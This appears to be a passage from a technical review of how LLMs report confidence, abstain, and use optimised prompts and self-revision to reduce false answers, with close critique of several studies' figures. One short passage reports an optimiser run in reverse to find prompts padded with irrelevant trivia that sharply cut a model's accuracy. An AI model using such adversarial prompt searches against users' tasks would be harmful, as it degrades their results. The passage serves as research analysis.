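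On GPT-5 mini, the simple threshold did better than I-CALM, giving 18 more right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. I-CALM did clearly better on Llama, but its lead in false-answer rate on Gemini was within the margin of error. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves J by an average of 28.7% over thresholding. That figure is the mean of the percentage changes for GPT-5 mini (−8%), Gemini (+16%) and Llama (+78%), so most of it comes from Llama. Averaging J across the models first gives a gain of 21%.

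Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know had erratic effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, while Llama answered only 0.2%.

J also depends on how good the guesses are, which complicates the result for Llama. Its reported rates imply that about 27% of its answers and guesses were right under I-CALM, compared with 30% under the thresholding prompt. Worse guesses raise J by making more of the abstentions appear justified. With 30% right, J would have been about 0.39 instead of 0.49, which is still well above 0.275. The false-answer rates don't have this problem because they count only the answers users would see.

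On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of 1,000 questions, I-CALM lowered GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate only from 87.3% to 87.1%, even though the model withheld about a quarter of its answers. Thresholding lowered the rate to 84.6% at the same coverage.

I-CALM improved the confidence scores themselves. With guesses included, GPT-5 mini's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.218 for the thresholding prompt. This passes the base-rate test, since one fixed confidence for every answer would score about 0.25. The other two models fail it. Llama's Brier score under I-CALM was 0.423, while a fixed confidence would have scored about 0.20. Its abstentions were informative, but its confidence scores were far too high.

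### What each part contributes

Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Without the request for confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The payoffs and principles make the model abstain more, while the request for confidence makes it abstain much less. Zong and colleagues interpret the confidence score as a self-assessment that prevents needless abstention. The score may also let the model signal doubt while still giving an answer.

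The principles did not make the model noticeably more knowledgeable. Its answers and guesses were wrong on 55.0% of all questions with them and 55.5% without them. The lower false-answer rate therefore came from withholding answers, and a user who needed a reply to every question would have gained almost nothing.

The principle of making no assumptions without evidence seems to have done some harm when used alone. The false-answer rate was 36.5%, but the error rate over all questions rose to 61.4%. The model may have guessed less carefully or not guessed at all. The effect disappeared with all five principles.

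Llama's false-answer rate on TriviaQA fell from 43.4% with a plain question to 28.7% with a prompt that asked for confidence and announced payoffs of +1 and −1, with no reward for abstaining. Coverage was 99.5%, so abstention can't explain the drop. Either more answers were right, or the new format made right answers easier for the grading program to recognise. Adding a reward for abstaining and the principles lowered the rate only slightly further, to 28.0%.

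### Whether models obey the payoffs

If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns A, then answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

(A + L) / (R + L)

This is the threshold rule from the section on mathematics, with a reward for abstaining added. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining +0.4, the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.70. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, the threshold is 100.4/101 = 0.994, so a model that followed the rule would answer only when it was nearly certain. The next table shows GPT-5 mini's behaviour without the five principles.

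| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.418 |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.445 |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.994 | 0.69 | 0.425 |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never worth answering | 0.43 | 0.285 |

(Zong and colleagues print a coverage of 0.564 in the first row, but that belongs to the prompt with principles. The coverages in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the other rates they report.)

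Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect. Under that penalty, the model would have scored about −2,900 points per 100 questions, compared with 40 for always saying "I don't know". The very large reward for abstaining had some effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when even a correct answer earned 39 points less than abstaining.

Smaller changes in the reward also failed to shift coverage as the arithmetic predicts. With a penalty of 1 and the principles included, Zong and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. Coverage should have fallen, but it rose from 58.9% to 60.5%. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, yet coverage varied between 50.9% and 58.3% with factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Scaling the payoffs therefore affected coverage more than raising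 the reward did, though it should have had no effect. Without the principles, however, offering a reward of 0.4 for abstaining instead of none lowered coverage from 84.8% to 68.9%. The payoffs seem to work mainly as a hint that abstaining is acceptable.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a broader test on ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points, which raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Neither the models' abstention nor their stated confidence changed much. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer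 made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then had each model state its confidence and used software to withhold the answer if that confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But every model still scored below 0, the score for never answering. The software applied the right rule, but the confidence scores were far too high, and GPT-5 mini's calibration error on these questions was 0.58.

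Other models may respond better to payoffs. In Moon's tests, described earlier, four leading models did abstain more as the stated target rose. Many of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive versions. This could explain the difference, but the studies also used different questions and prompts.

A model's decisions can still be related to its confidence even when it ignores the stakes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts an experiment in which rats choose between two options and then decide whether to wait for a reward. The model answers a question, its confidence is recorded, and it then decides whether to send the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. GPT-5 mini's confidence scores under I-CALM fit this pattern.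 They were mostly between 0.8 and 1 for the right answers it gave, and clustered around 0.3 for its guesses after abstaining. The model may well have a habitual confidence cut-off that announced penalties barely change.

Developers who want a particular false-answer rate would do better to set the cut-off themselves. Zong and colleagues tried this for GPT-5 mini, with a fifth of the PopQA questions as marked examples. They calculated an upper limit on the false-answer rate for each of 101 possible cut-offs, with all the limits holding together with 95% probability. The software then used the most permissive cut-off whose limit was below the target. With the cut-off chosen this way, the five principles in the full I-CALM prompt brought no extra coverage. At a target of 30%, the software accepted 43% of the remaining answers under a prompt with no reward for abstaining, 44% with the reward,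 and 43% with the full I-CALM prompt. The actual false-answer rates were 24% or 25%. At a target of 20%, it accepted 16% with I-CALM, compared with 20% and 25% with the other two prompts.

### Confidence when the instructions are reworded

A cut-off is only useful if the same answer gets roughly the same confidence each time. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. They used three measures:

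- Robustness compares the confidence in an answer across ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
- Stability applies the same formula to ten answers sampled from one prompt, using the largest group that share a meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much further apart the confidence scores are between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

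A good method should score high on all three. These are the results for six of the methods on TriviaQA, averaged over the models.

| Confidence method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Token probability | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
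| Probe on the end of the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Probe on the question only | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

SAPLMA, a probe on the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer, was the least robust and least stable method. In one example, it gave "Concave" a confidence of 1.00 and "Concave lens" 0.07, though both were right. Xia and colleagues suggest that it is sensitive to small changes in the last word.

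Verbalised confidence does very well on the first two measures, but a score that never changed would get a perfect 1 on both. Platt scaling shows how much the measures depend on the range of the scores. It leaves AUROC unchanged, but by squeezing the scores together it raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05.

Some confidence scores also varied far more than the average suggests. Asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its verbalised confidence was 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Rewording the request for confidence had a larger effect than rewording the instruction to answer. Across the four question sets, robustness was 0.913 in the first case, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.09, and 0.986 in the second. Some of that spread comes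 from the variants themselves, which included scales from 0 to 10 and phrases such as "highly likely" that the researchers converted into fixed numbers.

Zong and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o mini's overall results on PopQA, with its Brier score staying within about 0.02 across four versions. This doesn't show that a particular answer would keep its score, because some scores can rise and others fall while the average over thousands of questions stays level.

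The robustness measure also leaves out the cases that matter most here, because Xia and colleagues kept only the wordings whose answer had the same meaning as the answer to the default prompt. They kept 88% of the wordings on TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA, where more than a third of the wordings produced a different answer to the same question. Many of the differing answers were probably guesses about obscure subjects.

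Sensitivity is better evidence of how confidence would change in such cases. When two sampled answers to the same question had different meanings, the sensitivity of verbalised confidence was 0.089 if only one was right and 0.084 if both were right or both were wrong. The probability of "True" was more sensitive, at 0.347 and 0.231. A model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one is therefore likely to state much the same confidence as before. This is only indirect evidence about answers that change because of a document, since Xia and colleagues got their different answers by sampling repeatedly from one prompt. They also did not test sampling agreement.

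### Fixed prompts and misleading documents

The I-CALM experiments used factual questions with no documents attached. A fixed prompt makes a model withhold answers in which it already has low confidence, which helps with errors caused by missing knowledge. A false passage often leaves the model's confidence unchanged, so neither a reward for abstaining nor a cut-off on stated confidence is likely to catch the error. The principle against making assumptions without evidence may not help either, because the model can treat a false passage as evidence.

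A rough calculation shows how quickly a cut-off could fail. In the test with a 30% target, the software accepted about 430 of every 1,000 answers, and 103 of those were wrong. Suppose a false passage accompanies a fifth of the 327 right answers and makes three quarters of those wrong, about the rate in the *MisleadQA* experiments, without lowering the model's confidence. That adds 49 wrong answers and raises the false-answer rate from 24% to 35%, with the same prompt, model and cut-off. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it holds only if new questions resemble the marked ones.

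Even without documents, a single cut-off works better for some questions than for others. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.071 on questions about popular subjects and 0.179 on questions about obscure ones. A developer could set separate cut-offs for questions with and without attached documents, as long as the marked examples include misleading ones.

A prompt can also address the context directly. For example, in tests on clinical cases, researchers have warned the model that the supplied text may contain errors. Such a prompt may make the model too cautious about correct passages, as the instruction to use only applicable passages did in *MisleadQA*.

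## Prompts optimised automatically for calibration

Developers can also leave the wording of the prompt to an optimiser, usually another language model. If the optimiser scores prompts on calibration as well as accuracy, it might find better ways to ask for confidence than a person would.

### The search loop

Most methods repeat the same few steps:

1. The target model answers some marked training examples under the current prompt.
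2. Software scores the answers.
3. The optimiser reads the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. After several rounds, the software compares the candidates on separate validation examples and returns the best one.

Researchers then try the winning prompt on a test set that played no part in the search.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied version. Its optimiser reads the model's reasoning and any written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. It keeps a revised prompt if it scores better than the prompt it was revised from on a small batch of examples. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that score best on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt that solves a few unusual questions can therefore be chosen despite a poor average. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this selection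 method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the current best prompt.

The same search can find harmful context. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so GEPA searched for prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task or leaving out necessary information. The resulting prompt mixed irrelevant trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number, which is a misread instruction more than a false belief.

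### Where confidence enters

The simplest option is to show the optimiser how confident the model was in each wrong answer. Kuiper's *Iterative Prompt Refinement via Knowledge Alignment* does this for a model that screens studies for systematic reviews, using the model's confidence as one of three signals for diagnosing a misclassification.

Confidence can also be part of the score that selects the final prompt, but such a score can favour a less accurate prompt. Suppose the score is accuracy minus the Brier score. Under prompt A, the model gets 70% of answers right and always reports 100% confidence, which gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Under prompt B, it gets 66% right and always reports 66%, which gives 0.66 − 0.22 = 0.44. Prompt B wins, although it produces more errors and its confidence cannot separate them from the right answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found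 a similar pattern with hand-written prompts. Step-by-step prompting lowered a small Gemma model's calibration error on three sets of questions about cause and effect, but AUROC did not consistently improve.

A third option is to train a model to write prompts and use confidence in its reward. Chien and Huang (2025), in *CAPR*, train a refiner that rewrites the user's prompt, with a reward based on the confidence and accuracy of the resulting answer. It draws on external knowledge and is meant for long answers from models whose internals are hidden. The abstract reports reliable, calibrated confidence but gives no figures. (Prompt4Trust applies a related idea to medical image questions.)

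Long answers make such a reward harder to design. If a biography contains nine true claims and one false one, a single score for the whole text doesn't show which claim is false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which trains the answering model itself, argues that a Brier reward for the whole answer is a weak and brittle signal, because calibration concerns individual claims and the claims vary from one attempt to the next. A prompt refiner rewarded on the whole answer might well have the same problem.

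### Reflective Prompt Tuning

Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, use confidence both as feedback and for selection. Their target model, GPT-4.1, writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. Each round of Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT) has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 answers the whole training set, and the software computes the task score, average confidence and Brier score.
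2. A critic model compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes up to three diagnoses, with short labels such as "wrong bridge entity". It also assesses whether the confidence was appropriate.
3. A clustering program groups the diagnoses into 10 or 20 topics and keeps those that cover more than 10% of them.
4. The optimiser reads this report and the reports from all earlier rounds, then revises the prompt or stops.

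The earlier reports let the optimiser identify failures that have persisted through previous edits. The critic receives only wrong answers, so it can flag errors made with high confidence, but only the averages can show that confidence in correct answers was too low.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared RPT with a version of GEPA that receives confidence feedback but selects prompts mainly on task score. The table gives results for HotPotQA questions with passages supplied. The searches used 300 training and 300 validation questions, and the test used another 500. The last two columns, calculated from the final accuracy, give the Brier scores for always reporting 100% confidence and for always reporting the accuracy itself. The second of these scores is the threshold for the base-rate test.

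| Optimiser and method | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier at 100% confidence | Base-rate Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, RPT | 55.5% → 68.4% | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.316 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5, GEPA | 57.6% → 66.8% | 0.410 → 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.222 |
| GPT-5-mini, RPT | 55.5% → 65.2% | 0.438 → 0.309 | 0.348 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini, GEPA | 57.6% → 65.6% | 0.410 → 0.309 | 0.344 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, RPT | 55.5% → 65.8% | 0.438 → 0.326 | 0.342 | 0.225 |
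| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GEPA | 57.6% → 68.0% | 0.410 → 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, RPT | 55.5% → 64.6% | 0.438 → 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GEPA | 57.6% → 66.4% | 0.410 → 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.223 |

RPT did best with GPT-5 as the optimiser, where it led GEPA by eight questions out of 500. GEPA was more accurate with the other three optimisers. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, GPT-5 raised accuracy from 72.3% to 84.0% and cut the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.129, while GPT-5-mini reached only 74.0% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.256. On LiveBench-Math, GPT-5 reached a score of 70.5 and a Brier score of 0.174, and GPT-5-mini reached 65.6 and 0.287. RPT easily beat GEPA on LiveBench-Math, but its starting prompt already scored 58.1, compared with 40.1 for GEPA's.

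The Brier score's effect on prompt selection is also unclear. The paper lists RPT's 12 final task scores for both ordinary and confidence-aware prompt optimisation, and 11 are identical in the two lists. Either the Brier score rarely changed which prompt was chosen, or the two lists share some runs.

### How much of the Brier gain is better confidence

When a model reports 100% confidence for every answer, its Brier score equals its error rate. GPT-4.1 was close to that under the original HotPotQA prompt, with a Brier score of 0.438 and an error rate of 0.445. If it had reported 100% confidence throughout, the improvement in accuracy alone would have lowered the score from 0.445 to 0.316. That fall of 0.129 is about two thirds of the 0.197 that RPT achieved with GPT-5. By the same calculation, accuracy accounts for three quarters of the fall with GPT-5-mini and nearly all of it with Gemini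 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The rest of GPT-5's gain could come from a simple rule. The optimised prompt tells the model to report a confidence of 0.85 when one unambiguous passage directly supports the answer, about 0.55 when there is minor ambiguity, about 0.35 when the support is partial and at most 0.25 when it is tenuous. (The 0.85 may have been meant as a minimum or an approximate value, like the other levels.) At an accuracy of 68.4%, reporting 0.85 for every answer would give

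0.684 × 0.15² + 0.316 × 0.85² = 0.244

which is almost the measured 0.241. The model may have used the lower levels too, and sensibly, but the paper gives no AUROC that would show it.

None of the eight prompts in the table passes the base-rate test. Replacing every confidence score under the original prompt with 0.555 would have given a Brier score of 0.247, nearly as good as the score after the search. Across all three question sets, only two of the 24 final prompts pass, both from RPT with GPT-5. On LiveBench-Math, the prompt clearly passes, with a Brier score of 0.174 against a threshold of about 0.208. That threshold is approximate because the task score averages four kinds of problem. On Formula, the score is 0.129 against a threshold of 0.134, a difference too small to mean much with 200 test questions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared RPT only with other prompt optimisers. A fairer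 comparison would be with the most accurate prompt after recalibrating its confidence scores on the 300 validation answers.

Some of the accuracy gain may also come from how answers are worded. The optimised prompt includes rules such as copying the shortest matching phrase, giving only the year when the question asks for one, and writing "yes" or "no" in lower case. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that HotPotQA is sensitive to an answer's exact form. An answer that a reader would accept may therefore count as a confident error before the search and as a success afterwards, once its format matches. For such answers, both measures improve but the user gains little.

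The confidence rule also depends on the passages being true. A false passage that states its claim plainly counts as "one unambiguous supporting span", so a model following the prompt would report a confidence of 0.85. The experiments did not include false passages.

### Confidence in the first token

In classification, the answer is a label from a fixed list and its first token usually settles the choice. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, use the spread of probability over that token to choose examples for the prompt and to decide when to add more context. Their uncertainty score is

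log₁₀(H × (1 − P)² + ε)

where H is the entropy of the 50 likeliest first tokens, P is the share of the training examples that have the predicted label, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The factor (1 − P)² makes common labels count as safer. With an entropy of 0.5, the score is about −1.7 for a label that covers 80% of the examples and −0.35 for one that covers 5%.

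The method runs the model on labelled examples and, from those the model classifies correctly, puts the ones with the lowest uncertainty into the prompt. It then sets an uncertainty threshold that would catch 90% of the model's errors on the labelled examples. When the uncertainty on a new question exceeds this threshold, the system retrieves similar labelled examples, adds them to the prompt and queries the model again.

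With Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets, average accuracy was 72.1% with randomly chosen examples, 73.8% with the low-uncertainty examples and 78.1% with the full method. Constant retrieval, which retrieves extra examples for every question, averaged 72.3%. Almost all of the full method's lead over constant retrieval comes from CB, a small set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, where the full method got 82.1% right and constant retrieval 48.2%. On the other five datasets, the full method averaged 77.3% and constant retrieval 77.2%. For Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues report an average of 73.83% for constant retrieval, but the six figures in that row average 77.17%, which is higher than the full method's 76.00%.

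The reduction in retrieval is more convincing, since the full method retrieved for only 49% of questions on average with Qwen2.5-7B. But the method needs token probabilities, and its threshold catches only errors the model makes with low confidence. On the five-level film-review set SST5, it retrieved for 95% of the questions and accuracy stayed at about 51.5%, so the uncertainty score was of little use there. Adding label frequency to the score lowered the average Brier score from 0.206 to 0.192, again mostly because of CB.

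### Overfitting to the examples

A search that tries many prompts will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 67%, and each answers 24 validation questions. The standard error of each score is 9.6 points, so if the errors were independent, the best score would be about 15 points too high. With 300 questions, it would be about 4 points too high. The real overstatement is smaller because prompts tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones.

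*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) suggests that optimisers rely on repeated attempts to find a good prompt. Choosing among five new variants worked better than accepting every revision, but testing a single variant before accepting it made no significant difference. In one test, the benefit came mainly from having more attempts.

Gains from prompt optimisation often shrink on new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found an average improvement of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples over 17 runs. In three of the 12 runs where validation accuracy rose, test accuracy fell. Many individual answers also changed even when the net gain was small. On MMLU, the new prompts corrected 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers but made 23 correct ones wrong. A recalibration fitted under the old prompt would need refitting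 after such a change.

In other papers, the effect of optimisation on test scores ranged from a clear gain to a large loss. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks, yet the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks with unfamiliar topics. The search in *SPLICE* (2026) gained 5.9 points on validation examples from SST5 but only 0.1 on test examples. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had 30 training examples of school mathematics, and its prompts scored 34.0% on the test, down from 62.4% for the starting prompt.

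*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) is more relevant to hallucination because its models judge whether a text supports a claim. Two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the development set but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new examples. Every prompt gave the wrong verdict on 49 of the 120, and in 40 of those the model rejected a claim that the text supported. The prompt search slightly changed how readily the model accepted claims but did not make it better at checking them.

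### Moving a prompt to another model

Evidence is mixed on whether prompts optimised for one model help another. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved puzzle accuracy and 16 reduced it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported an average change of −1.4% after transfer on a test of whether one text implies another. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), optimised prompts produced four gains on one model's weakest group of examples. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and all four became losses on GPT-4o-mini.

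These experiments measured task performance. Confidence instructions may transfer even less well between models, because a rule with fixed confidence levels suits a particular level of accuracy. If a model that was right only half the time reported 0.85 for every answer, its Brier score would be 0.37, far worse than the 0.25 for always reporting 0.5. A developer who changes models should therefore check the confidence scores again on marked answers, even if accuracy does not fall.

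### Starting from a bad prompt

An optimiser can also miss the cause of the errors. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting prompt, taken from GEPA's published materials, asked for the final answer before the working, so the working came too late to help. GEPA's revisions asked for step-by-step reasoning and careful checking but never put the working first, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

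After Liu and colleagues swapped the fields by hand, the same prompt scored 85.59% without any search, and GEPA added less than a point. Using a stronger model as the optimiser did not reveal the fault either. Liu and colleagues' own method, VISTA, gives the optimiser a list of common failure types and tests several explanations in each round. Starting from the faulty prompt, it scored 87.57% with the list but only 22.97% without it, so most of the improvement came from people telling the optimiser which kinds of failure to look for.

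GEPA can sometimes recover from a poor starting prompt. In *ESPO* (2026), it raised average accuracy from 31.12% to 70.91% when started from deliberately weak prompts. One included an instruction to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. A fault like that is visible in the instructions and pushes the errors in one direction, so an optimiser that reads the failures has a good chance of finding it. A fault in the order of two output fields is harder to spot because the failures look like bad arithmetic.

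Confidence prompts can have the same kind of fault. RPT's starting prompts ask for the reasoning, then the answer, then the confidence. A prompt that asked for confidence first would make the model commit to a number before working out its answer. RPT might not fix that order, because it tells the optimiser to keep the output format stable.

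## Revising the parts of an answer that score low

A system can also use confidence to choose which parts of an answer to rewrite. Unlike recalibration or abstention, rewriting can fix a wrong claim, but it can also make a correct claim wrong.

### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both effects by asking eleven models each question a second time. If a model starts with accuracy A, keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy afterwards is

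A × k + (1 − A) × c

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% and corrected 23.9%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few errors to correct. A model with 90% accuracy has to correct 9% of its errors for every 1% of its right answers that it makes wrong, to keep its accuracy from falling.

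Changing the prompt mostly trades off keeping right answers against correcting wrong ones. Across three question sets, Llama 3 8B kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. With a prompt that stressed confidence, it kept 96.2% and corrected 14.6%. With one that told it to look for errors, it kept 67.8% and corrected 48.7%.

More recent open models also have mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 29 of them a second pass without new evidence. The second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which excludes many factual questions.

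### Rewriting doubtful facts with confident ones

ConFix, an early method for choosing what to revise, treats a long answer as a set of single facts. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, describe these steps:

1. A strong model such as GPT-4 splits the answer into facts.
2. The answering model gives each fact a confidence score.
3. Facts at or above the answer's average confidence become references.
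4. For each remaining fact, the model lists the details it may change, reads the references, and either corrects the details or replies "NoError".
5. The model scores the new version. ConFix accepts it if its confidence is higher than before, and otherwise tries again for a limited number of rounds.

GPT-4 also scores how relevant each fact is to the question. That score counts towards the paper's measure of calibration but does not affect which facts ConFix rewrites.

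Suppose a model describes an invented observatory in four facts. It opened in 1912 (confidence 0.95), it stands on a hill (0.90), its first director took office at the opening in 1921 (0.55), and it celebrated its centenary in 2021 (0.60). Only the first fact is false, because the observatory opened in 1921. But that fact scores above the average confidence of 0.75, so ConFix uses it as a reference. ConFix might then change the director's appointment to 1912 and the centenary to 2012 to match it. The confidence of both facts could well rise to 0.85 as a result, and ConFix would accept the changes. Average confidence would rise from 0.75 to 0.89, but the number of false facts would rise from one to three.

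Yuan and colleagues tested ConFix with five models on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. (The abstract mentions four datasets and six models.) GPT-4 judged whether each revised fact was better, the same or worse. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Facts revised | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
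| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 108 | 50 | 26 | 32 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 83 | 41 | 24 | 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 207 | 14 | 26 | 167 |
| Llama 2 13B | 418 | 223 | 82 | 113 |
| All five | 818 | 329 | 159 | 330 |

Across all five models, the revisions worsened about as many facts as they improved. With Llama 2 7B excluded, they improved 315 facts and worsened 163. No model detected more than 31% of its false facts, and Vicuna 7B detected almost none.

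Yuan and colleagues blame Llama 2 7B's failure on poor calibration. Its written confidence had the highest calibration error of the five models on LongFact. On ASQA, however, its error of 0.261 was close to the 0.254 of Vicuna 13B, which improved more than twice as many facts as it made worse. Another possible cause is the rewriting itself. About two thirds of the facts that Llama 2 7B flagged were wrong, so many of its rewrites probably replaced one wrong statement with another. GPT-4 also counted a revision as worse if it repeated another fact in the answer, which is easy to do with the references in the prompt. The "better" and "worse" counts are therefore only rough measures of how many errors were fixed and how many correct statements were made wrong.

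The paper doesn't compare ConFix with a version that rewrites all the facts or a random selection of them, so it can't show whether choosing facts by confidence helped. ConFix also needs many extra calls. If an answer has ten facts and five score below average, one round takes 26 calls: one to split the answer, ten to score the facts and three for each fact to be revised.

A less risky option is to make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of replacing it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a prompt that contains a fact and its confidence, with instructions to remove or generalise any uncertain detail without adding information. In the observatory example, the centenary in 2021 might become a centenary "in the twenty-first century", which would be less useful but still true. The false opening date would probably stay as it was because its score would still be high.

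### Keeping the more confident answer

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, use confidence to choose between whole answers. Their method, C2R, measures the confidence of an answer by its lowest token probability. If the first answer's confidence reaches a threshold, C2R returns that answer. Otherwise the model writes and answers five sub-questions, then answers the main question four more times, each time with a different pair of sub-questions and their answers in the prompt. C2R replaces the first answer with the most confident new one only if the new answer's confidence is higher by a set margin.

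That margin is there because extra text raises confidence. On average, answers given with sub-questions were 0.3 points less accurate than the first answers, but their confidence was 0.11 higher. Since the sub-questions did not improve accuracy by themselves, the gain had to come from choosing well between the old answer and the new ones.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts text, images and video. MMMU has questions about images and EgoSchema has questions about videos, while the other three sets contain only text.

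| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | MMMU | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 67.1% | 38.6% | 62.6% | 50.2% | 68.0% |
| All five sub-questions in the prompt | 67.7% | 42.6% | 65.3% | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| Two sub-questions whose answers the model judged best | 67.3% | 43.2% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| C2R | 69.2% | 44.3% | 65.7% | 51.9% | 71.5% |

C2R gained 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.1 for using all the sub-questions and 1.0 for letting the model judge them. With only one new answer to choose from instead of four, it still gained 1.6 points on MMLU, compared with 2.1 for the full method. These results are fairly good evidence that confidence helps, and C2R did not lower accuracy for any combination of model and question set. A fairer test would also compare C2R with a majority vote over the same five answers, which Jang and colleagues did not do. They did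 compare it with votes over step-by-step solutions, and a vote over forty solutions beat C2R on MMLU (71.0%) and MMMU (56.6%) but not on EgoSchema (69.0%).

Jang and colleagues report only net gains, so the number of correct answers that C2R changed to wrong ones is unknown. One of their examples shows how this can happen. The model was asked whether the politician Bobby Jindal's high school mascot would eat kibble, and it correctly answered yes, because the mascot is a bulldog. The sub-answers did not include the school's name, and one contained the claim that mascots "do not consume food". Most of the new answers were then wrong.

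When C2R does not stop at the first answer, it makes ten extra calls. It stopped at the first answer on about 68% of MMLU questions, so on average it used only 5.7 times as many tokens as a single answer, compared with 35.7 times for a vote over five step-by-step solutions. These figures count each output token as four input tokens.

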